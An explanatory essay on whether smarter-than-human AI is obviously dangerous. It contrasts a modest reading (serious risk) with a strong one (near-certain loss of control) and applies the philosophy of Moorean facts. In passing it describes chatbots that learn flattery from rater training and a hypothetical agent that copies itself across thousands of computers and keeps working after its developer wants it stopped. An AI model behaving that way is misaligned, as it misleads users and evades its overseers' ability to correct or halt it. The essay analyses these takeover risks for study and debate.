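# Is Smarter-Than-Human AI Obviously Dangerous? A Modest and a Strong Reading of the Claim

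## What does it mean to say that smarter-than-human AI is obviously dangerous?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, from proving theorems to planning a war. The leading AI companies say openly that they want to build systems able to do anything a person can do, and some researchers expect systems far beyond human ability to follow soon afterwards. Some of the same researchers think the result could be human extinction. A number of people go further and call the danger obvious, so obvious that any argument for the opposite must contain a mistake somewhere, even if nobody has found it yet. (Philosophers call a belief that can outweigh arguments in this way a Moorean datum.)

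Whether that last step is fair depends on what "obviously dangerous" means. It can mean that building such a system is a risk nobody should take lightly, or that building it would almost certainly end badly. People use the same words for both claims, but the second needs much more evidence.

### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction by Rob Bensinger, Mitchell Howe and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, defines it more strictly as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The difference between "most"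 and "all" could matter, because a system that outperformed everyone at most cognitive tasks but was hopeless at strategy would be much less worrying.

An agent is something that pursues objectives using a picture of the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a person who wants to travel to New York, so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. A program that could do the same, and find a train if the airline cancelled the flight, would also be an agent.

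An agent's goal, as the term is used here, is the outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards. The standard example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program. If an opponent blocks one of its plans, it switches to another, but it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. *The Problem* points out that this doesn't require human-like desires or feelings.

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour its makers intend, and a system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from the intended ones. Misalignment happens easily even with today's methods. For example, developers often train chatbots to produce answers that human raters will score highly. This predictably leads to flattery, because the training rewards pleasing answers rather than the helpful ones the developers wanted.

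Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An example would be an agent that has copied itself onto thousands of computers its developer cannot find, and that keeps working on a task the developer now wants to cancel. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events, uses the term more loosely. It treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically counts. In that sense, the claim that humans will lose control of advanced AI is already true and not very interesting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines the term much more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. People arguing about superintelligence need this stricter sense.

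### The modest reading and the strong reading

The modest reading of the claim is this:

> Building agents more capable than humans, with goals we are unsure of, carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, writes that "building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire." Playing with fire is dangerous, but it doesn't always end in harm. He advises extreme caution and offers the line as background to a longer argument for catastrophe, whose premises he then assesses one by one.

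The strong reading is this:

> If developers build such agents before anyone has solved alignment, humans will almost certainly lose control.

Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They add that they are not exaggerating.

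The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out the conditions on their claim, so it is easy to argue against the title by mistake. *Book Review*, a piece on the forum LessWrong, restates the claim with those conditions, saying that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, then everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold that superintelligence must kill everyone no matter who builds it or how. *The Problem*, which they both reviewed, allows that safe ways of building it exist in principle.

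### How the two readings differ

The two readings differ most plainly in how probable the harm is. "Serious risk" covers anything from a few percent upwards, and 5% is a convenient floor. "Almost certainly" means something like 95% or more. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% also puts it above 5%, so on probability alone the strong reading implies the modest one. The relationship is more complicated once the conditions are included.

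The severity of the harm is harder to compare, because "catastrophe", "loss of control" and "doom" each cover several outcomes. The mildest is a setback, in which a system escapes control and people shut it down, but only after enormous damage. The next is disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose their say over the future. The worst is extinction. *Levels of Doom*, another forum essay, argues for separating disempowerment from extinction, because "doom" tends to be ambiguous between them and people end up arguing about different outcomes. For example, a critic might object that an AI system could care about humans just enough to keep some of them around. That is a decent reply to a prediction of extinction, but not to a prediction of disempowerment, because the surviving humans would still have no say over the future. But some people already feel disempowered by the world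 as it is and are fine with that, so they would not call disempowerment doom at all.

The strong reading, as stated, extends only to loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* states that extinction or catastrophe need not follow even if humans can never regain control, though it expects the results to be poor and to last indefinitely. A person could accept the strong reading but reject the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for this reason.

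How severe a harm would be is also a separate question from how likely it is. In 2023 many senior AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the worst possible harm, but the statement gives no probability for it, so someone who puts the chance at 2% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 98%.

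The two readings also start from different assumptions. The modest reading assumes that people are unsure what goals the agents have, while the strong reading assumes that alignment is unsolved, regardless of what anyone believes. Usually both assumptions hold, but one can hold without the other. If a company had solved alignment but couldn't prove it, outsiders would still be unsure about the system's goals, so the modest reading would apply to them even though the strong reading would not. If a company wrongly convinced everybody that its system was aligned, nobody would be unsure, but the strong reading would still imply disaster.

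The claim also depends on what is supposed to be obvious. On the modest reading, it is obvious that there is a risk. On the strong reading, it is obvious that the bad outcome will happen if the condition holds. A reader can accept the first without accepting the second. Yudkowsky drew this contrast himself in an article for *TIME* magazine, quoted in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). He says that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone dies, and he means this not as "maybe possibly some remote chance" but as "that is the obvious thing that would happen."

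### Intermediate readings

Many people hold views between the two. They may think catastrophe has a one-in-four chance, or that it is more likely than not but far from certain. The reviewer in *Book Review* takes the book's thesis very seriously but is less confident in it than Yudkowsky and Soares are. The table below compares some published estimates. Carlsmith's are his own, and the others come from *The Problem*.

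| Who | Estimate | Of what | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | about 5% | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | none |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | over 10% | the same | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | none stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat" | none stated |
| Jan Leike, August 2023 | 10% to 90% | extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | none stated |
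| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | over 90% | human extinction | no aggressive policy response soon |

These numbers are less comparable than they look. Carlsmith's 5% already includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070, so his estimate of the danger if somebody does must be higher. He defines "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which permanent disempowerment could cause without killing anyone. Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, gave a range so wide that it covers nearly every intermediate reading, and it probably reflects how little anyone knows. The table also leans towards alarm, because *The Problem* collected its figures to support a case for halting development, and researchers who find the whole scenario implausible do not appear.

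### Certainty about a risk and certainty about an outcome

Someone can be certain how large a risk is and still think that things will probably go well. A person about to roll a twenty-sided die can be certain that the chance of rolling a one is 5%, and should expect not to roll a one. Likewise, a person who finds the modest reading obvious may be optimistic on balance.

The risk from superintelligence cannot be worked out by inspecting a physical object, as the odds of a die roll can. A probability here measures how much confidence the evidence supports, so "the risk is certainly at least 5%" means that the evidence clearly does not justify more than 95% confidence in avoiding catastrophe. A critic of the modest reading therefore has to justify near-certainty of safety. The strong reading is easier to refute, because it is enough to show that humans would have, say, a one-in-five chance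 of keeping control with alignment unsolved. An argument can easily refute the strong reading without coming close to refuting the modest one.

If somebody built a superintelligence with alignment unsolved and humans stayed in charge, that outcome would count heavily against the strong reading. The modest reading could still have been correct, since something with a 5% chance of happening usually does not happen.

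### What the strong reading implies about overall risk

The strong reading has an "if" in it. It gives the chance of losing control supposing that alignment is unsolved, and leaves open how likely that is. Take it as given that somebody builds the agents. The overall chance of losing control is then

> P(loss) = P(loss | unsolved) × P(unsolved) + P(loss | solved) × P(solved)

where the bar means "given that". The first product is the risk that comes from unsolved alignment. Say that loss of control is 99% likely given unsolved alignment, and that there is a 5% chance that alignment will be unsolved when the agents arrive. The risk from this source is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, or about 5%. A person with those two beliefs accepts the strong reading in full and nonetheless thinks that humans will very probably be all right.

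The risk depends on the second number, the chance that alignment is unsolved. If that chance is 50%, the risk is about 50%, and if it is 95%, the risk is about 94%. If it is one in a thousand, the risk is also roughly one in a thousand, which is well under the 5% floor, and the modest reading no longer follows. Some people would reasonably call a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction serious too, but they are using a lower floor. So the strong reading implies the modest one only when the chance that alignment is unsolved is not negligible. Strictly, the risk should also be multiplied by the chance that losing control would be a catastrophe, because the modest reading is about catastrophe and the strong one covers only loss of control.

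Conversely, someone who rejects the strong reading might put the chance of losing control at only 40% if alignment is unsolved, but be 90% sure that it will be unsolved. Their overall risk estimate is then 36%, about seven times that of the believer in the strong reading in the first example. Whether someone accepts the strong reading is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are overall.

MIRI's researchers put the risk of extinction above 90% because they hold other beliefs besides the strong reading. In *The Problem* they call the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade "extraordinarily low", and they expect somebody to build one unless governments step in. If extinction happens only when somebody builds superintelligence, alignment is unsolved at the time and everyone dies as a result, then a total above 90% requires each step to be more than 90% likely given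 the ones before it. Three steps at 95% each would give only 86%. If governments stopped anyone from building superintelligence until alignment was solved, the overall risk could be low even if the strong reading were true.

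## When may a belief be held fixed against argument?

A Moorean datum, more often called a Moorean fact, is a belief so well supported that any philosophical argument against it is more likely to be flawed than the belief is to be false. The name comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In his 1939 lecture "Proof of an External World", he held up his hands and said, "Here is one hand, and here is another." He argued that hands are things outside the mind, so such things exist. He considered this proof perfectly rigorous and thought it probably impossible to give a better proof of anything.

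Many people find Moore's reply to the sceptic about the external world infuriating. The sceptic argues, often carefully, that nobody can know whether there are any hands. People normally answer an argument by finding the faulty premise and explaining what is wrong with it. Moore instead thought he could know that the argument contained a mistake without knowing where it was.

### Running an argument backwards

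In a valid argument, if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. But even when the premises are plausible, someone who finds the conclusion incredible can accept that the argument is valid and reject a premise.

A standard sceptical argument uses the example of a brain in a vat, whose experiences a scientist produces by stimulating it:

> 1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat.
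> 2. I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat.
> 3. Therefore, I do not know that I have hands.

A follower of Moore keeps the first line and reverses the rest:

If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat. I know that I have hands, so I know that I am not a brain in a vat.

Both arguments are valid, so logic cannot settle which to accept. Answering the sceptic this way is a Moorean shift, which means rejecting a premise of a valid argument because it is more credible that the conclusion is false than that the premise is true.

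Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, defends the shift by arguing that a deductive proof "can be no more than an invitation to compare plausibility." In his favourite example, Moore answers some idealist philosophers of his day, who held that time is unreal, by saying that he had eaten his breakfast before his lunch. J. M. E. McTaggart's argument against time needed the premise that being past or future is a property an event has on its own, not a relation it stands in. It is hard to see how anyone could be surer of that than of having had breakfast first, since Moore could remember his breakfast, while McTaggart's premise just seemed true to McTaggart.

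The usual complaint is that Moore begs the question by assuming exactly what the sceptic disputes. Barry Stroud, a philosopher who thought scepticism deserved a deeper answer, illustrated the complaint with a detective story, which Lycan retells. Someone has murdered a duke in a country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone in the house from the duke's secretary, eliminates every name but the butler's, and says he knows the butler did it. The master detective points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice would look ridiculous if he replied that the master must be wrong because he knows the butler did it. Stroud thinks Moore's reply to the sceptic is no better.

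Lycan answers that the apprentice made a blunder anyone can recognise by trusting a list from the secretary, who was himself a suspect. Nobody has found a similar blunder behind Moore's belief that he has hands. A sceptic who thinks there is one has to argue for it, and the premises of that argument go into the comparison like any others. This is a good defence of Moore's belief, but it would be a poor defence of the many confident beliefs that do rest on something like the secretary's list.

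Lycan therefore sets strict conditions on what counts as common sense. In his account, a common-sense proposition is about something a person noticed at a particular time and place. It uses no technical concepts, and it is an instance of a generalisation that nearly everyone would accept, such as "some things happen before other things do". The generalisation is too obvious to be worth saying, and a person who denied it out of the blue would seem unwell, not merely mistaken. People also keep believing such things even when shown convincing indirect evidence to the contrary. Lycan admits that "I know I have hands" may fail this last condition, since some people find scepticism tempting.

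### Lewis, Armstrong and the word "any"

In 1996, David Lewis gave the usual definition of a Moorean fact, as something we know "better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument to the ..." (quoted in Pickavance 2011, *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*). Like Moore's own remarks, the definition is comparative. But it covers any philosophical argument, including those nobody has invented yet, so it is much harder to satisfy than a comparison with one argument. Moore may know that he had breakfast better than he knows the premises of McTaggart's argument about time, but this doesn't show that the same will hold for every future argument about time.

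A Moorean fact can be more abstract than the fact that one has hands. In 1983 David Armstrong, an Australian metaphysician, treated it as a Moorean fact that inductive inference is rational, meaning that it is reasonable to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He argued that if laws of nature were nothing more than regularities in what happens, induction would be irrational. He concluded that, since induction is rational, laws must be something more. A critic may well reject his view of laws, but the argument shows that someone who accepts a Moorean fact can use it to rule out a whole theory.

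### Kelly's search for a norm

Thomas Kelly examined what could justify holding a belief fixed against argument in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005). As Pickavance explains the idea, someone who declares a belief a Moorean fact is partly predicting that they will never meet an argument that rationally undermines it. They are also adopting a policy of judging any argument against the belief to be a bad one. The policy makes sense only if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, they will have trouble finding out, because they will have dismissed the argument that should have changed their mind. So they need a rule for deciding when the policy is reasonable.

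One possible rule is to keep whichever claim seems more plausible. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard explains why this fails, and notes that Kelly makes a similar point. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two collections are the same size exactly when their members can be paired off with none left over. But every positive whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on), so by this principle the two collections are the same size. Anyone who thinks this through should accept the principle and give up the claim that seemed more plausible at first.

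Restricting the rule to plausibility after careful reflection would not give followers of Moore the result they wanted. Some sceptics have reflected very carefully and still find their premises more plausible than the claim that they know they have hands, so under the revised rule they should be sceptics. If "more plausible" simply means "more worthy of belief", the rule is true, but anyone who uses it to settle the dispute assumes the answer.

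Confidence is also a poor test of which belief to keep. Moore often wrote about how certain he felt, which suggests a rule of keeping the belief one is more confident in. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, objects that such a rule would license wishful thinking. He imagines a believer in astrology who is so sure of it that no new information would change his mind. The believer's confidence is no reason to think astrology true. Kelly raises further problems for the appeal to confidence. The choice should depend on evidential certainty, meaning how confident the evidence entitles one to be, and actual confidence is only a rough guide to that. Moore seems to have seen the difficulty, because he asked, but didn't answer, "how on earth is it to be decided" which of two things it is rational to be most certain of.

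Kelly accepts the norm that a Moorean argument is good exactly when keeping the common-sense belief is more reasonable than accepting all the sceptic's premises together. He rightly calls this close to trivial, but it at least sets the right test, since what is reasonable depends on everything one knows.

Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, develops this last point using the requirement of total evidence. If Sherlock Holmes has some evidence against Colonel Mustard and much more against Professor Plum, he would be irrational to set aside the evidence against Plum and conclude that Mustard did it. Kelly thinks that philosophers who follow Descartes make this mistake by first setting aside their ordinary beliefs, including many that amount to knowledge, and then deciding what to believe from whatever is left.

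Kelly answers the charge of dogmatism by distinguishing knowledge from prejudice. It is dogmatic to reject a theory because it conflicts with a prejudice, but not because it conflicts with something one knows. He concedes that a prejudice can feel like knowledge, and that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it. The reply therefore works well for beliefs about hands and cows, which everyone but the sceptic agrees are knowledge. It is much less useful when people disagree about whether a belief is knowledge.

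### Cases against principles

In 2005, Kelly tried to give his near-trivial norm more content by comparing judgements about particular cases, such as "I know that there is a table in front of me," with general principles, such as a rule about what knowledge requires. He noticed that philosophers often give up a principle because of a single case. For example, most philosophers stopped believing that knowledge is just justified true belief after Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a case of this kind, someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is.

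As Rinard reconstructs the argument, the sceptic wants people to keep one principle about knowledge and give up an enormous number of judgements about cases, such as the judgement that one knows one has hands or that there is a table in the room. That would be reasonable only if judgements about cases counted for almost nothing, in which case a single example like the stopped clock could never have refuted a principle about knowledge.

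Rinard replies that a principle should sometimes override judgements about a great many cases. Suppose a man commits the gambler's fallacy, judging that tails is more likely whenever a fair coin has landed heads several times in a row. He then learns the principle that each independent toss of a fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. The principle conflicts with hundreds of his judgements, and he should give up all of them.

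Her other example is closer to scepticism. A man who has never studied philosophy thinks he is justified in being completely certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, that there is a book on the table, and so on. A philosopher points out some far-fetched possibilities in which these beliefs are false, and the man realises he cannot definitively rule them out. Most epistemologists would say he should stop thinking he is justified in being completely certain of any of these things, although he may still know them. Here one principle about certainty overrides a huge number of judgments about particular cases, and it looks a lot like the sceptic's principle about knowledge.

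These examples refute the general rule, but they do not show that the sceptic is right. The number of cases matters if the judgements about them are independent, but it matters very little if the same confusion produced all those judgements.

Pickavance's simpler objection is that nothing in the definition of a Moorean fact limits it to particular cases. Many philosophers treat a general principle as fixed, the law that no proposition is both true and false. A sceptic could therefore declare her own principle about knowledge a Moorean fact, adopt the policy of rejecting any argument against it, and predict that nobody will undermine it. She would be using Moore's method to reach the opposite conclusion. Pickavance sympathises with Moore and doesn't expect many sceptics to win, but if anyone can declare anything a Moorean fact, the declaration isn't evidence that it's true.

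### Why science can do what philosophy cannot, and a doubt about it

A belief can be held fixed against philosophical argument and still be open to revision on other grounds. Lycan says that scientists can correct common sense or even trash it entirely. It was once common sense that the Earth is flat and does not move. Physicists have shown that a granite boulder, which seems as solid as anything, is almost entirely empty space. Lycan denies that a philosopher could produce such a result from premises that merely seem true.

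Kelly explains the difference with probabilities. Suppose that a scientific theory looks so absurd that one gives it a chance of one in a thousand. The theory makes a certain observation 99% likely. If the theory is false, the chance of that observation is only one in ten thousand. Somebody looks, and there it is. By Bayes' theorem, the theory's probability is now

> (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

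New evidence can take a theory from absurd to likely in one step, and even people who had thought it absurd can agree that it should. Philosophical theories can rarely be confirmed this way. Peter van Inwagen, for example, holds a theory on which there are no chairs, but as Kelly remarks, suddenly finding that we had too few places to sit would not confirm it.

Rinard thinks this contrast is much less clean than it looks. Her main example is special relativity. According to common sense, it is simply a fact whether two people are brushing their teeth at the same time. In special relativity, the answer depends on the reference frame, and no frame is more correct than any other. But a rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, holds that one frame is correct, which leaves common sense intact. It makes the same predictions as special relativity, so no experiment could decide between the two theories.

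Physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler, so their case against the common-sense view of time relies on the principle that simpler theories deserve more belief. Rinard points out that this principle is philosophical. An argument is no stronger than its weakest premise, so if the physicists' argument succeeds, this principle must be more credible than the common-sense view. And if one philosophical premise can be that credible, an argument made up entirely of such premises could in principle overturn common sense too.

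Kelly's point about surprising predictions does not answer this, because the two theories make the same predictions, and their success supports both equally. A more promising reply is that the principles scientists rely on may deserve more trust than those of philosophers, because science has a track record of bridges that stay up and laptops that work. Rinard answers that the first scientist, with no track record, would still have been right to prefer the simpler theory. Readers may disagree, since someone who had never seen simpler theories do better than complicated ones might reasonably hesitate to give up an obvious truth for a simpler theory.

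Rinard also argues that experience could overturn even the belief in one's own hands. In the example, doctors can cure cancer with a drug made from human hands, and they ask for volunteers. Surgeons replace the donated hands with artificial ones that look and feel exactly the same. A volunteer who wakes after the operation with what seem to be their own hands should believe that the hands are artificial. The example shows that a belief can be as secure as any we have and still depend on circumstances, though it gives nobody a reason to doubt their hands today, since no one is being offered such an operation.

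Rinard isn't a sceptic, and she thinks that accepting scepticism is ultimately self-undermining. She concludes that nobody can dismiss an argument merely because it is philosophical. One has to look at the premises and make the comparison, and the Moorean shift may still be the right response after that.

### What gives a Moorean argument its force

If confidence is not enough and "more reasonable" is close to trivial, something else must explain why Moore's argument about hands seems so much better than an astrologer's. McPherson thinks indirect evidence explains the difference. In his example, two friends add up their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. If both know that one of them is much better at sums, they can reasonably accept her answer without finding the other's mistake. In a Moorean argument, we likewise have reasons to think that one claim is better supported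 than its rival before we know what is wrong with the case for the rival.

McPherson lists five kinds of indirect evidence: how confident people are in each claim, how far people without a philosophical theory agree, how much else one would have to stop believing, how well each claim fits with trusted ways of finding things out, and whether there is a credible debunking explanation of the belief. A debunking explanation accounts for why a belief seems well supported in a way that gives good reason to think it is not. He applies these to several arguments with the same form as Moore's. In one, a man raps on a brick and concludes that the physicists who say it is mostly empty space are wrong. In another, a man points at a table to refute mereological nihilism, the theory that only things without parts exist. The table below shows how McPherson scores these arguments against Moore's.

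| | "I have hands", against scepticism | "This brick is solid", against atomic physics | "This table exists", against mereological nihilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | favours the belief | favoured the belief at first | favours the belief |
| Agreement | favours the belief | favoured the belief at first | favours the belief |
| What else would have to change | nearly everything | beliefs about solidity | many beliefs, but in a simple way |
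| Trusted ways of finding out | favour the belief | favour the physics | under no threat |
| Credible debunking explanation | no | yes | yes |
| Does the argument work? | yes, if any does | no | no |

The debunking explanation for the brick is that people confuse being solid with having no visible holes. The subtler explanation for the table is that people are sure a table is there, rather than nothing or a disguised Martian, and may mistake this for certainty that the table exists over and above the particles that make it up. Some philosophers told McPherson they think the argument about the table works, so his verdict on the table is less secure than the one on the brick.

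The brick example also shows that a proposition can stop being a Moorean fact. Before atomic theory, it could have been reasonable to use the solidity of a brick to refute a flimsy piece of metaphysics, but it no longer was once physicists had good evidence for atoms. A belief can be held fixed against some arguments and not others, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is Moorean without specifying the rival argument.

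McPherson's main target is the Moorean argument against moral error theory, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. The argument relies on beliefs that hardly anybody doubts, like the belief that torturing innocent children for fun is wrong. McPherson thinks it is much weaker than Moore's own argument because there are so many credible ways to debunk moral judgements, such as by pointing to their sensitivity to disgust and self-interest. He does not conclude that error theory is true, and he thinks there are good ordinary arguments against it. But if he is right, even a belief that nearly everyone holds with complete confidence may not be enough on its own to support a Moorean argument.

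One of McPherson's five indicators is that a change would overturn most of what one believes. Resisting such a change seems sensible, but its size should count only to the extent that the beliefs at risk have support of their own. Rinard describes someone from an isolated village who learns everything he knows about the outside world from a traveller called Alice. Then Bert, a friend with an excellent record of spotting liars, tells him that Alice made it all up. Believing Bert would mean giving up hundreds of beliefs about foreign countries. That is no reason to trust Alice, because all of those beliefs rest on her word. Rinard uses the example against a different theory, that one should revise one's beliefs as little as possible, but it applies to McPherson's indicator as well.

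### How much doubt the premises must carry

Simple arithmetic can make the comparison between a belief and the premises against it more precise. Let F be the belief that someone wants to hold fixed, and suppose that the premises of a valid argument together entail that F is false. If F is true, the premises cannot all be true, so at least one of them is false. The probability of F therefore cannot be higher than the probability that at least one premise is false. That in turn cannot be higher than the sum of each premise's own probability of being false:

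> P(F) ≤ P(at least one premise is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + … + P(premise n is false)

Adams and Levine define a proposition's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. They give the general result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can never exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Here the conclusion is "not F", so its uncertainty is the probability of F.

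Suppose F has a probability of 0.95 and the argument against it has five premises. The doubts about the premises must add up to at least 0.95, so the average doubt is at least 0.95 / 5 = 0.19. At least one premise must be at least that doubtful, which means its probability is no more than 0.81. This holds even if nobody can say which premise it is. The following table gives the highest probability that the least probable premise can have, for different probabilities of F and numbers of premises.

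| Number of premises | F at 0.60 | F at 0.95 | F at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.9525 | 0.9505 |

Long arguments are harder to dismiss by looking at their premises one at a time. If F has a probability of 0.95 and an argument against it has twenty premises, each premise could be slightly more probable than F, and F could still be right. But the premises together would have a probability of at most 0.05, so it matters that Kelly compares the belief with the whole set. This is also a reason to be suspicious of long arguments in general, since small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about all of them together.

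The arithmetic also supports less than Moore claimed. Bertrand Russell had made a sceptical argument that rested on four assumptions, and Moore replied that he was more certain of knowing that he was looking at a pencil than of any single one of them. If that knowledge has a probability of 0.99, the sum guarantees only that at least one of the four assumptions is no more probable than about 0.75. The other three could be almost certain, though Moore needed only one doubtful assumption to reject the argument.

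None of this shows that F is probable, and the same inequality also limits how probable F can be. Someone who gives each of five premises a probability of 0.98 has total doubts of 0.10, and so cannot consistently give F more than 0.10. A person who starts with F at 0.95 and all five premises at 0.98 has to lower F, lower their confidence in the premises, or do some of both, and the inequality doesn't determine which. To justify keeping F at 0.95, and not just report how strongly they feel, they need evidence that supports 0.95 even after they take the case for the premises into account.

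The bound applies only to valid arguments, and many good arguments are not valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who sees a thousand white swans and infers that all swans are white. The conclusion may be false even if the observations are beyond doubt. One can make the argument valid by adding the premise that if the observations are correct, so is the conclusion. Doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about that premise.

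### Tests for a Moorean datum

1. Is the belief better supported than the other side's premises taken together, once one has properly considered what can be said for them? This is the comparison that Moore and Lycan ask for, with Kelly's emphasis on the whole set of premises and Rinard's warning that first impressions can be backwards.
2. Does the total evidence justify the confidence, or do people merely feel confident? Kelly and McPherson both insist on the difference.
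3. Do people with no theory to defend agree on the belief, and can they state it without technical concepts? The agreement is one of McPherson's indicators, and both conditions are among Lycan's marks of common sense.
4. Would giving up the belief mean giving up many others that have support of their own? This is McPherson's indicator, with the restriction that Rinard's story about Alice suggests.
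5. Does the belief fit with trusted ways of finding things out, and is it free of credible debunking explanations? McPherson's brick fails on both counts.
6. Is the challenge purely philosophical, or does it come with observations and successful predictions? Lycan and Kelly allow that a Moorean fact can yield to these, and Rinard argues that a philosophical challenge can sometimes be strong enough too.
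7. Could the belief survive arguments that nobody has thought of yet? Lewis's definition requires this, and so does Kelly's prediction.

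## Can the modest reading be held fixed?

People who find the modest reading obvious usually compare superintelligence with something else that would worry almost anyone, and rarely argue for the reading at length. These comparisons support slightly different conclusions, and none of them yields a probability.

### Aliens, geniuses and a bottle of poison

In October 2025 the blogger Dynomight published a post called *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*. It describes a spaceship on its way to Earth with 30 aliens aboard. They don't breed much faster than humans, they bring no better technology, and no more ships are coming. But each of them has an IQ of 300. In outline, the argument is:

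> 1. If aliens with an IQ of 300 were about to arrive, nobody could be sure that their arrival would be fine.
> 2. AI with an IQ of 300 may arrive in the next few decades.
> 3. Nobody knows what such an AI would be like, so we should be no surer about it than about the aliens.
> 4. So nobody can be sure that its arrival would be fine.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. Dynomight told one reader that the goal was to find the scenario with the fewest assumptions, which would be "the hardest to dispute". Dynomight thinks the risk is quite large, but admits that this "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument." So the alien scenario supports the claim that the risk is above zero, and anyone who wants to show that the risk is serious has to add to the argument. The second step only makes the matter urgent, and the modest reading doesn't need it, because that reading is about what happens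 if somebody builds such a system.

Some people don't find the aliens frightening. One commenter on Hacker News saw some potential concerns but nothing that would end civilisation, since there are only 30 aliens. Another replied that within ten years the aliens would be running Dell and selling laptops with chips of their own design.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offered a much bigger version in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He asks what a national security adviser should tell the head of state about this "country of geniuses". He expects the adviser to call it perhaps the most serious danger to the nation in a century or more, and thinks it would be absurd to dismiss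 it.

Most people would probably agree with the adviser, but that doesn't quite commit them to the modest reading. Of the five dangers Amodei lists, only autonomy risk is about what the geniuses themselves want. The other four are that terrorists could hire them, that a dictator could use them to seize power, that they could put everyone else out of work, and that the world could change too quickly to stay stable. An adviser would have to worry about most of this even if the geniuses were perfectly obedient. Advisers also have to prepare for things that probably won't happen, so the alarming report is little evidence of the odds. Amodei himself thinks things will probably go well if people act carefully. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", and denies that first principles make it inevitable or even probable.

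The bottle of poison illustrates a different point. Few people could explain what strychnine does to the nervous system, but they know not to drink from a bottle marked "poison". Likewise, a critic who demands to know exactly how an AI would hurt anyone is asking for more than people normally need before they take care. This is a good reply to that critic, but it relies on a kind of knowledge that nobody has about superintelligence. Whoever labelled the bottle knew what was in it, and people knew that strychnine was poisonous because it had killed people and animals. The closest thing to a label for superintelligence is AI researchers' warnings, which are only as good as the reasons behind them.

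An unmarked bottle from the back of a shed is a closer match. It may well contain lemonade, but drinking from it is a serious risk, and the modest reading claims roughly the same about superintelligence.

### How serious is "serious"?

One of Dynomight's readers objected that everything has a non-zero risk of happening, and Dynomight agreed. If the modest reading meant only that the risk is above zero, it would be true of any technology and nobody would need to defend it.

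The claim becomes stronger as the floor for "serious" rises. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) shows why even a small probability matters by calculating that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Gowers, a mathematician, took up the question recently and still doesn't know how worried to be. The table applies the same arithmetic to different floors, assuming a world population of eight billion.

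| Floor for "serious" | How sure of avoiding catastrophe a critic must be | Expected deaths, if the catastrophe is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | more than 99.9% | 8 million |
| 1% | more than 99% | 80 million |
| 5% | more than 95% | 400 million |
| 10% | more than 90% | 800 million |
| 50% | more than 50% | 4 billion |

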